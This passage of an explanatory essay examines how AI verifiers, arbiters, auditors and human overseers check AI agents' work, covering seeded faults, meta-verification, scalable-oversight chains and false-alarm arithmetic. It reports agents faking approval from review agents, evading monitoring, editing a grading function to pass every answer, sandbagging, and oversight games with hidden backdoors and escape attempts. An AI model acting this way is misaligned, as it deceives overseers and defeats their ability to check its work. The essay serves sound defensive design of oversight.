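If the system had stored only "not accepted", nobody would have learned about these disagreements. Appeals require a record of each verifier's verdict. That record also lets a person review the disputed cases first and notice if one verifier is regularly the only one to approve.

### How critiques turned into facts

The proof system also kept a library of lemmas, which are small proved statements that can serve as steps in a larger proof. An AI model extracted them from the proof attempts and the verifiers' reviews, and was supposed to copy only those that the source both stated and proved.

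That rule works for proofs, but a critic often proves a small statement to show that an argument fails. One stored lemma reads: "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The verifier was correcting the arithmetic in an attempt it was reviewing. The correction is right, but the equation came from a rejected argument, and the library didn't record that. A later agent could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about the problem.

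The runs added 93 lemmas, of which 24 (26%) came from critiques of rejected attempts. Agents received 1,469 answers from the library, and 174 of them cited at least one of these 24 lemmas. Most of those 174 answers went to the run in which GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs. That run had produced no critiques of its own and got them from the other runs through the shared library.

The 26% is not an error rate. The other 69 lemmas also came from attempts that nobody had approved, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the critiques made later proofs worse. The extractor accepted what the critics wrote but filtered the proof-writing agent's work. Xu and colleagues found that it took an average of about 0.25 lemmas from each deliberately fabricated proof, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt.

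The simplest fix is to extract nothing from critiques, but that would lose any useful mathematics they contain. The alternative is to store each statement with its source and whether that source asserted it, refuted it or derived it while refuting something else. The system also needs to record when a source turns out to be wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a design for shared agent memory, keeps a statement's origin separate from whether it still applies. For example, a booking confirmation is still authentic after someone cancels the booking, but it no longer applies.

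Recording a statement's status doesn't help unless the system acts on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded agent-memory products with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. Two of the products, one of them with a non-default setting, returned the withdrawn policy in every test and ranked it above the new one, even though they had marked it as withdrawn. Agents then took the action the new policy prohibited in 43% of trials. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts only reduced this to 37%, because nothing in the text they received showed which policy was outdated. Removing withdrawn records before the agents saw them reduced it to zero.

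Where possible, a program should set each claim's status from the verifiers' verdicts, since models are not very good at sorting claims themselves. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods for filing new claims as accepted, pending or rejected. With the best method, 25% of the entries written to the accepted store didn't belong there. All six methods used a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

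### Judges that pick a side

A checker may not say "I can't tell" even when it is allowed to. *Cherry-pick Override*, a 2026 study by a different Xu, had AI judges compare factual claims with evidence people had already collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

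In the dataset, 150 of the claims are labelled as having conflicting evidence. The panel picked a side on 28 of them (19%), and four newer models judging alone did so on 21–48%. These judges had detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting", with three worked examples. When the instructions only named and briefly explained the four options, the newer models picked a side on 59–64%.

The judges often picked a side even after identifying evidence for the other. In one version, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. The same happened in 23 of 33 cases for Claude Sonnet 5, and in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 for two openly available models.

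Listing counterevidence and then ruling against it isn't always a mistake, because some evidence is weak. The labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one thought three should stay unresolved and the other thought two should, but they didn't choose any of the same claims. Xu therefore doesn't claim that humans would confirm any of these rates. The gap between the detailed and brief instructions is stronger evidence, because the same models judged the same claims under both.

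This matters more for an arbiter than for an ordinary verifier, because an arbiter sees only disputes, where the evidence is likely to be mixed. Its stated confidence helps little, since the panel averaged 90% confidence when it wrongly picked a side and 93% when it was right to pick one. Clear instructions about when to leave a dispute unresolved seem worth including, because they made the judges pick a side less often without making them call one-sided evidence conflicting more often.

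A designer can also take the final decision away from the arbiter. The arbiter lists what each side has established, and a program marks the dispute unresolved if both lists contain something that would matter. This will leave some easy disputes unresolved. Even when GPT-5.6 Terra made the final decision itself, listing the evidence first made it call one-sided evidence conflicting 20% of the time instead of 9%.

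Arbiters may also settle conflicts between their own instructions without mentioning them. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as a helpful assistant and a cautious one. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but never mentioned it in half of their responses to ordinary tasks. An arbiter told both to avoid delaying refunds and to prevent double payments might also fail to mention the conflict, so the designer should ask it about conflicts separately.

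### What a split verdict is worth

In the earlier example, the shop's two verifiers each miss 20% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound changes, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, they disagree about 82, of which 22 are faulty. A disputed change has a 27% chance of being faulty, compared with about 1% for a change that both approved. If both have to approve, the shop loses the 60 sound changes among the 82. An engineer who judged all 82 correctly would save those 60 without letting any more faults through.

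The stakes determine whether the dispute is worth settling. Let *q* be the chance that the disputed change is faulty, *H* the harm if the shop releases a faulty change, and *D* the harm if it holds back a sound one. The average harm is *q* × *H* from releasing the change and (1 − *q*) × *D* from holding it.

With *q* at 27%, the shop should hold the change if *H* is more than 2.7 times *D*. If *H* is $500 and *D* is $50, releasing costs $135 on average and holding costs about $37, so even a perfect way of settling the dispute is worth no more than about $37. If the shop can undo the change within minutes and *H* is only $20, releasing it costs about $5 on average, which hardly justifies spending time on the dispute.

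### Choosing a response

The quickest response is to follow the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models debated 1,754 questions, and 686 debates ended in a two-to-one split. The lone dissenter was right in 175 of these, about one in four. Following the majority may be tolerable when mistakes do little harm, but it can overrule the one checker that noticed the problem. In 13 of 27 cases where the *Cherry-pick Override* panel wrongly picked a side, one judge had declined to and was outvoted. Letting a single "conflicting" verdict decide would have reduced such errors from 19% to 10% of the conflicting claims, but accuracy on one-sided claims would have fallen from 78% to 67%.

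When checkers disagree, it helps to know how often each one objects, because an objection from a verifier that rarely objects is stronger evidence than one from a verifier that objects to everything. The three AI judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, disagreed largely because some were consistently stricter than others.

Another response is to call in an arbiter. The *Scientific Coding* panel sends any disagreement among its three judges to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra. But an arbiter can introduce more errors than it corrects, as happened when He and colleagues let a language model read the debates and overrule the majority. They suggest the model shared the debaters' blind spots. A small statistical model did better. It was trained on features of the debates, such as who changed position and whether the dissenter offered new arguments, and 81% of its reversals were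 right. However, they used the same questions to tune how readily it overruled the majority and to score it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when language models judged cases that a different kind of model had confidently got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, but a designer shouldn't assume that one more model will judge independently. An arbiter is worth using if it has been more accurate than the majority on past disagreements with known answers, or if it has access to evidence that the panel lacked.

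Gathering that evidence directly is often better. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 pieces of code without running them. The vote was four to three on 16% of the pieces, and the majority was right on only 62% of those. Running a fifth of the available tests on just these pieces, and replacing one of the majority's votes with the result, raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%.

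But running the same tests on every piece and ignoring the models gave 87.6%. The tests had an advantage because they came from the full set that determined which code counted as correct. Even so, a test that takes few resources should run every time, and only evidence that takes many should wait for a split vote. Nearly two thirds of the panel's errors occurred where the vote wasn't close, so a system that investigates only close votes would miss them.

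A human is the natural choice to settle disputes about what the shop wants, such as whether to refund postage, because no test can. But the engineer can't look at every dissent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. People also disagree, as the two reviewers of the conflicting claims did. Requests to the engineer should therefore contain a narrow question, such as "Does the provider ignore a repeated request?", and each verifier's original reasons.

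The last option is not to act. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier can approve an answer, ask for a revision or abstain. If the two agents still disagree after three rounds, the system gives no answer. This is safe for a question that can go unanswered, but holding back the refund change leaves the old fault in place, and some customers still don't get their money. Before choosing this option, the designer has to check that doing nothing is safe.

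The right response therefore depends mainly on the cost of waiting and on whether the shop can undo the action.

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The action can be undone** | Run a test if it's cheap; otherwise follow the majority | Follow the majority, watch the results and be ready to reverse |
| **The action can't be undone** | Hold it, gather evidence, then ask a human | Take the smallest safe step and ask a human at once |

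The bottom right cell is the hardest case because customers are waiting and the shop can't easily recover money it has paid out twice, although it can reverse a software change. The shop could have a person check the provider's records for each unanswered refund request before paying again. That is slow, but it pays the customers who are owed money while the dispute about the automatic version continues.

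The engineer may not answer either. She could be asleep when the request arrives, so the request needs a deadline and a default action if she misses it. If the default is to release the change, her silence counts as approval, just as the Claude verifier's silence counted as a refusal.

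## Who checks the verifier, and where does the checking stop?

If the engineer can sleep through a request, someone should be able to notice that too, but that person can also fail. This is the endless chain again, and the problem is much older than software. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband hires to watch his wife.

In his Nobel lecture of December 2007, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz looks for the reasons people enforce many rules reasonably well, even though Juvenal's question seems to rule out enforcement altogether. Each guardian would need another, and an infinite supply of guardians "is not usually available".

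Some rules need no guardian because a device enforces them, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some guardians are honest by conviction. Self-interest can also lead guardians to do their job. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials broke this up with a sting operation, partly because it helped their careers. Voters can remove elected supervisors, which gives even selfish ones a reason to keep the guards honest.

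Hurwicz also describes a ring of three guards. The first protects the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He says this works if being watched makes a guard truthful. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that it would, because each guard in a ring has some power over its own monitor and the guards may collude.

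A straight line of monitors is also vulnerable to collusion. In Strulovici's model, each monitor investigates the one before and can take a bribe to keep quiet. To outbid the bribe, the reward for exposing a colleague must be at least as large as the colleague's punishment. But a large reward also tempts a monitor to accuse without investigating, and only the risk of an even larger punishment deters that. Rewards and punishments therefore have to keep growing along the line. If the budget is limited and investigations sometimes fail, honest monitoring breaks down at the far end first, then at each earlier monitor, back to the first. Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically.

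All of this concerns guards who could do the job but might prefer not to. The shop's verifier does its checks but still overlooks lost replies, so better incentives wouldn't help. One of the economists' solutions also works for blind spots, because it exposes a monitor that misses a fault equally well whether the monitor couldn't see the fault or didn't look.

### Money missing from the till

Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) shows how to make a monitor's effort visible without hiring a second monitor. The 2010 working paper of the same title introduces the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the till, so Bob counts it every night and reports whether the money matches the bills.

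If Ann pays Bob a bonus for each mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus when everything matches, he will always report a match. A fixed wage gives him no reason to lie or to count.

Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage until he has counted the money.

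The payments must make counting worth more to Bob than skipping it. Suppose Bob values the effort of counting at $1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays $10 for a correct report on those nights and $1.11 on the others. If Bob counts, he earns $2 a night on average (0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $1.11), or $1 after his effort. If he skips the counting and always gives the same report, he also averages $1, whichever report it is. Slightly higher payments therefore make counting the better choice. In general, if Ann leaves the till alone on a share μ of nights, she pays 1/μ times the cost of counting for a correct report on those nights and 1/(1 − μ) times that cost on the others. If she tested Bob by taking money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay $100 for a correct report of the theft.

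This avoids the endless chain with an argument about shortcuts. Suppose Bob finds an easier way to do the job. If it would change his reports in some situation that Ann can arrange, she can do so and catch him. If it would never change his reports, whatever anyone else did, it detects theft just as well as counting, and she can let him use it. Rahman shows that under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of possible actions, there is no need to keep asking about shortcuts to the shortcuts.

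The scheme fails if Bob learns when Ann has taken money, for example from a waiter who saw her. Also, if a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for truthfully reporting the theft. A designer who copies the scheme should grade a checker only on cases whose answers are known, and never penalise it for an unexpected alarm that might be right.

Versions of the scheme are common. Rahman mentions images of bombs that the US airport security agency superimposes on inspectors' X-ray screens, government investigators who smuggled nuclear material across the border to test patrols, and images of known quality mixed into the work of online labellers.

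### Planting faults among the shop's changes

The shop's verifier is a rented AI model that earns no wage, so the shop uses the same trick to measure how well it checks. A *seeded error* is a known fault planted on purpose to see whether a checker catches it. The engineer can take old changes, put back bugs that the shop once fixed, and send them to the verifier disguised as ordinary work. She should also include some changes known to be sound, or a verifier that rejects everything will get a perfect score. A separate program has to keep the list of planted faults where the verifier can't read it, and block the faulty changes from release even if the verifier approves them.

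How many faults does she need? If the verifier misses a share *m* of such faults, independently, its chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate for which a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*.

| Planted faults, all caught | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
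|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Showing that the verifier misses less than 1% of faults therefore takes about 300 faults with no misses. If it misses one of the 300, she can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%, and she would have to extend the test to about 475 faults in total, with no further misses, to claim a rate below 1%.

The calculation treats each fault as a separate trial, so she learns little more from 300 near-copies of one bug than from a few. If she plants ten kinds of fault and thirty of each, a perfect score puts the miss rate on that mixture below 1%, but for a single kind, such as double payments, it shows only that the rate is below about 10%. She also has to start the count again whenever the shop changes the model or its instructions. An AI verifier can get through a prepared set of 300 quickly, but some of the faults should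 go through the ordinary queue, in case the verifier is more careful when the work looks like a test.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

Catching all 300 planted faults is evidence only about faults of the same kinds. If a share *u* of the real faults are of other kinds, the verifier could miss all of those, and its overall miss rate could be as high as *u* + (1 − *u*) × 1%. With *u* at 5%, that is about 6%. In the coffee-ordering study, half of the recurring problems that people found fell outside the verifier's scoring categories. If a team planted faults only from those categories, its verifier could catch all 300 and still miss half of what goes wrong.

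Planting more faults doesn't help, because *u* stays the same. The 99% recall on the CRED benchmark of economics papers has the same limit, and so does Rahman's argument about shortcuts, since Ann can only arrange situations that occur to her. The consistency floor doesn't require known faults, but it doesn't reveal when checkers are consistently wrong.

Random audits can find faults that the planted set misses, because they examine what the worker really produced. The engineer picks approved changes at random and has someone examine them thoroughly. By the same arithmetic, three hundred audited changes without a fault would put the share of faulty approvals below 1%, provided that the auditor would have recognised the faults. The auditor should therefore use different evidence from the verifier, such as the payment provider's records. When an audit or a customer complaint reveals a new kind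 of fault, the engineer can add it to the planted set. This gradually reduces *u*, although she never learns its size.

### Checking the faults that a verifier reports

Another way to check a verifier is to have a second model read its objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this while training a model to write and check mathematical proofs.

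The verifier reads a proof, lists any faults and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. At first, its reward in training depended on how close this score came to a human expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and used those grades to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing a fault lowered the reward even when the score was right.

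The average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier was trained to get high grades from it, so some of the rise could come from learning quirks of the meta-verifier's grading.

Meta-verification shortens the chain of checks because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. But it works only when the verifier reports a fault. The meta-verifier is instructed to treat an analysis that finds no faults as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, so it can catch false rejects but not false accepts.

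To catch faults that a single analysis might miss, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof counted as correct if no analysis found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. These automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

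Repeating a check doesn't catch errors that the verifier is blind to. Here it could even entrench the blind spots, because a flawed proof that passes every reading counts as correct, and the next round of training trains the verifier to approve it. The competition results show little sign of this. The finished model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three mathematics contests. Each of those proofs passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and human experts accepted the proofs. But contest problems are a well-explored kind of mathematics, and a shared misunderstanding seems more likely on unfamiliar work.

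A meta-verifier can count a verifier's misses only if it is told which errors exist. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), it receives an expert's account of each proof's real errors and checks whether the verifier found them. This exposes misses on proofs an expert has already examined, much as planted faults do. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead limits when a second model can overrule the first. The first model checks a rewritten version of a proof, and the second may dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original that supplies what the objection says is missing. A designer could impose the same rule on an arbiter to keep it from overturning a correct rejection.

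### Longer chains of overseers

Some AI researchers hope to use a chain of checkers deliberately. People would trust a weak model to check a somewhat stronger one, then use the stronger one to check a model stronger still. The chain isn't endless because it starts from a model people trust, but every check in it has to be reliable.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such chains would succeed. They had models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In one, for example, an attacker hides a backdoor in a program and a guard has to spot it. They rated the models as attackers and as guards using Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which the guard's chance of winning is

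1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating)/400)).

They then related these ratings to each model's general ability and calculated the best number of links for a given gap in ability between the first guard and the stronger final model. With a 400-point gap, the estimated chance that the whole chain would succeed was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% in a simulated escape attempt. The debate figure is weak too, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Larger gaps made success less likely.

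Adding links to a chain of guards makes each link's task easier but creates more links that can fail. In a hypothetical game, guards have a 400-point advantage over equally able attackers, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles. A single guard facing a model 400 points stronger has a 50% chance of success. If a model of intermediate strength is added between them, each of the two guards has a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four links, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. If guards have no advantage, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two links only 6%. Engels and colleagues likewise found that a single link is best in games that favour the attacker.

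These are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and assumed that one step's result doesn't affect the next. Their models are now old and had been told to deceive. The shop's worker is honest, so the percentages don't apply to it, but the warning about length does. A chain of AI models can't make up for a check that favors whoever makes the mistakes, and a double payment that looks like ordinary retry code gives the worker that advantage even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

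### A check that needs no judgement

The chain of checkers could end with a device, like Hurwicz's tyre spikes. In the shop, the equivalent is a program that compares two totals, or a proof assistant. Nobody can persuade such a checker, and it doesn't get tired.

Somebody still has to decide what a proof checker checks, as with the misstated Erdős problems. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs and prove the fixes correct. It follows three attempts in detail, in which the proof checker accepted three of the agent's six submissions and rejected the other three. None of the checker's replies concerned whether the fix was the right one. In two of the attempts, the agent had described a behaviour with three possible outcomes as though it had two. The checker then could not distinguish a right fix from a wrong one, however much more the agent proved.

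The double refund came from the same mistake. A refund request can succeed, fail or get no reply, and the worker treated no reply as a failure. A proof based on that assumption would be valid, but customers would still be paid twice. *Theoria* (2026), which has AI models check informal reasoning step by step, describes a similar limit. If the first step misreads "at most" as "at least", every later step can still be valid.

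A device can therefore end the regress about whether someone did the checking properly, but a person still has to judge whether it was the right check.

### What a human adds

People are poor final checkers of other people's conclusions, and AI may make them worse at it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 hard two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Then they read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got the model's suggestions on what to look up.

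The participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so their research added nothing to its accuracy. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They moved toward wrong answers less strongly than toward right ones, so the research had some value. But many of them believed the model because they found no evidence against it, including one who wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

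The participants were mostly amateurs in these subjects and the model dates from 2023. Experts might do better, and the result is weak evidence about more elaborate methods. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, the participants did best when they exchanged the fewest messages with the model. That fits a simple strategy of answering when they already knew and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy improves on the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't, so the benefit disappears as models improve.

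Human checkers may become less reliable the longer they oversee agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

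This position paper reports no new measurements. The evidence for fatigue and for excessive trust in machines is old and comes from many fields. The evidence that working with AI agents causes lasting damage to judgement is newer and thinner, and relies partly on self-reports and on a study of people writing essays. The feedback loop through training is a plausible prediction. A designer can act on the fatigue without accepting the paper's other claims.

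Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and enforcing breaks. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's work, so that a missed one triggers a rest or retraining. These measures don't rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the measures could turn into workplace surveillance, so the shop should use a missed error to adjust the engineer's workload and keep it out of her performance review.

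No study here gives a safe number of reviews per day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overload can begin unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. This could have happened to the investigators who received over a thousand pages of AI-written analysis and could only spot-check them. Forty approvals in a four-hour morning leave the engineer six minutes for each. At the 20 minutes that Recchia's participants had, she could do twelve, and those participants still didn't beat the model. She may need less time because she knows the shop's code, but she can find out only by planting faults in her own queue and checking whether she misses more as it grows. An AI verifier could finish this test in a day, but with one planted fault each working day, the engineer would need about three months without a miss to show that she misses less than 5% of faults, and more than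 a year to show less than 1%.

As a reviewer of routine changes, then, the engineer is slow, easily influenced and hard to certify, but she is far more useful earlier in the process. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that their oversight included setting limits beforehand and planning with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. The engineer can say that the shop doesn't refund postage, which no verifier can supply, or take a minute to ask what happens when a reply gets lost.

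A person can also end the chain of checks by noticing results, even with as many blind spots as anyone else. Hurwicz's voters do this without reading the agency's files, because they suffer when it fails and can remove whoever is in charge. Similarly, the bookkeeper and the customers know nothing about retry code, but a missing or doubled payment matters to them, and the engineer can switch the system off when they complain. This works only if the harm is visible, reaches someone who will report it, and can still be put right. For harm that nobody would notice or could undo, the shop has to rely on its planted faults and audits, and should let the agents do less.

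### Two people to confirm a match

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, users of remote biometric identification systems may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as faces. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

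The rule doesn't apply to this kind of system until 2 December 2027. It is one of the duties for high-risk systems, which an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Separate verification keeps the two people from influencing each other. But both start from the system's proposed match, as Recchia's participants started from GPT-4's answer, so both may be biased towards accepting it. An organisation could reduce this bias by showing each person several similar faces without marking the system's choice. If it sometimes left out the right face, it would also learn how often they choose a face when none of them is correct.

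## When does adding checkers make a system worse?

The drawbacks of a second check can together outweigh the benefit of catching more errors, although the EU's two-person rule is based on the assumption that it helps, or at least does no harm. A second check takes time and money, raises false alarms and can go wrong in ways of its own. It may also make the first checker less careful, or encourage whoever does the work to take more risks.

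### Two nurses and one dose

Children's hospitals around the world have had nurses double-check medicines for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The nurses nearly always made the second check when the hospital required it, but rarely made it independently. Many checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew something about the first nurse's answer. Doses with a primed double check had no fewer and no less serious errors than doses with a single check. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

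When nurses double-checked doses without being required to, errors were fewer and less serious, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, a UK charity. But a nurse who asks for an extra check may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't show that hospitals would do better by making checks optional.

A hospital can easily overlook the problem because, as *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out, a record that two nurses checked a dose doesn't show that they checked it separately. The second nurse can also look at an error and miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have corrected 29 errors when they double-checked, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

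Some evidence is more favourable to double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If those double-checks took as long as the ones Westbrook and colleagues timed, the nurses spent about 124 hours double-checking for each error they prevented. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking, partly because most studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent.

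An AI verifier that reads another agent's conclusions is primed in much the same way. In a small pilot for *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review three samples and report errors. A second copy read the resulting 15 findings and could reject any of them, and a third copy made the final decision. Both approved all 15. Judging by the accuracy score, only about a third of the findings were right, so the two extra stages seem to have approved around ten mistaken ones.

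### Why more guards can mean less security

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes three ways that adding guards at nuclear sites can backfire. In a *common-mode error*, an added safeguard creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Guards have keys and weapons, so a traitor among them is more dangerous than an outsider. If, hypothetically, one guard in a thousand would help thieves, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with fifty has about a 5% chance. In *social shirking*, each guard is less watchful because others are on duty. In *overcompensation*, people who feel well protected take risks they would otherwise avoid.

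In an AI system, each new verifier is another program that can crash, leak a password or follow malicious instructions hidden in the code it reads. Requiring every verifier's approval makes technical failures worse, as happened in the proof search by Xu and colleagues, where this requirement could hardly ever be met. A worker can also fake an approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents.

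Social shirking is harder to predict for AI. A model doesn't get bored, but it might be more lenient if its instructions mention a later reviewer. Nobody seems to have measured this. A more obvious risk is that the engineer reads less carefully once two verifiers have approved a change.

We can calculate how much less careful verifiers can become before adding a second one stops helping. In the worked example, one verifier misses 20% of faults and two together miss about 9%. Suppose each becomes less careful because of the other, while the correlation between their errors stays at 0.3. Once each misses 36% of faults, the pair misses 20% and is no better than the original verifier alone.

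Overcompensation could also cancel the benefit. If the number of faulty changes in every 1,000 rose from 100 to about 230, the two verifiers together would let through 20, as many as the original verifier did alone. The worker probably won't produce that many more faulty changes just because a second verifier reads its code, but the engineer might feel safer and give it harder, riskier tasks, which could easily double its fault rate.

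### False alarms when misconduct is rare

Even if nobody's behaviour changes, a checker can raise more alarms than people have time to read. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on logs of AI agents doing benchmark tasks. Human reviewers at METR had labelled the logs. The auditors looked for *reward hacking*, in which an agent games its score, and *sandbagging*, in which it hides its ability. In one log, an agent had edited its grading function to pass every answer, and all the auditors recognised this as reward hacking.

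When set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not apply to real sandbagging, because researchers typically produced those logs by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the logs at all.

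As with Ghafouri's verifiers, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare, even if the false-positive rate is only 5%. Selena Zhang found severe attempts to evade monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of coding sessions. The table shows how an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would perform on 10,000 sessions, assuming a person needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm.

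| Sessions with misconduct | Caught | False alarms | Human time per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 490 | 41 minutes |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 500 | 11 hours |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.8 | 500 | 104 hours |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the sessions in each row are innocent. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises Hall and Thompson's result as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-positive rate, that ratio implies misconduct in 3–4% of logs, which is more than Zhang found for either behaviour.

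Another auditor can help here, as long as its job is to dismiss alarms. Suppose a person investigates a session only if two auditors flag it, and the auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.3. In the 0.1% row, false alarms fall from 500 to about 170, and catches fall from eight to about seven. The person then spends about four hours per case found instead of 11. But this works only if the second auditor doesn't see the first one's verdict.

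Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate doesn't require knowing which alarms are real. If the auditor catches a share *r* of misconduct and wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent sessions, and it flags a share *q* of all sessions, then the share with misconduct is

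(*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If *r* is 80%, *f* is 5% and the auditor flags 6.5% of sessions, the estimated share of sessions with misconduct is 1.5/75, or 2%. The estimate is less reliable when misconduct is rare, because a small error in *f* then changes the result a lot. If the auditor actually flags 6% of innocent sessions, the true share is only about 0.7%.

Auditing can also be expensive before anyone reviews an alarm. Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to analyse the Hugging Face attack. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the money presumably went on analysing other evidence.

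### Asking for another review

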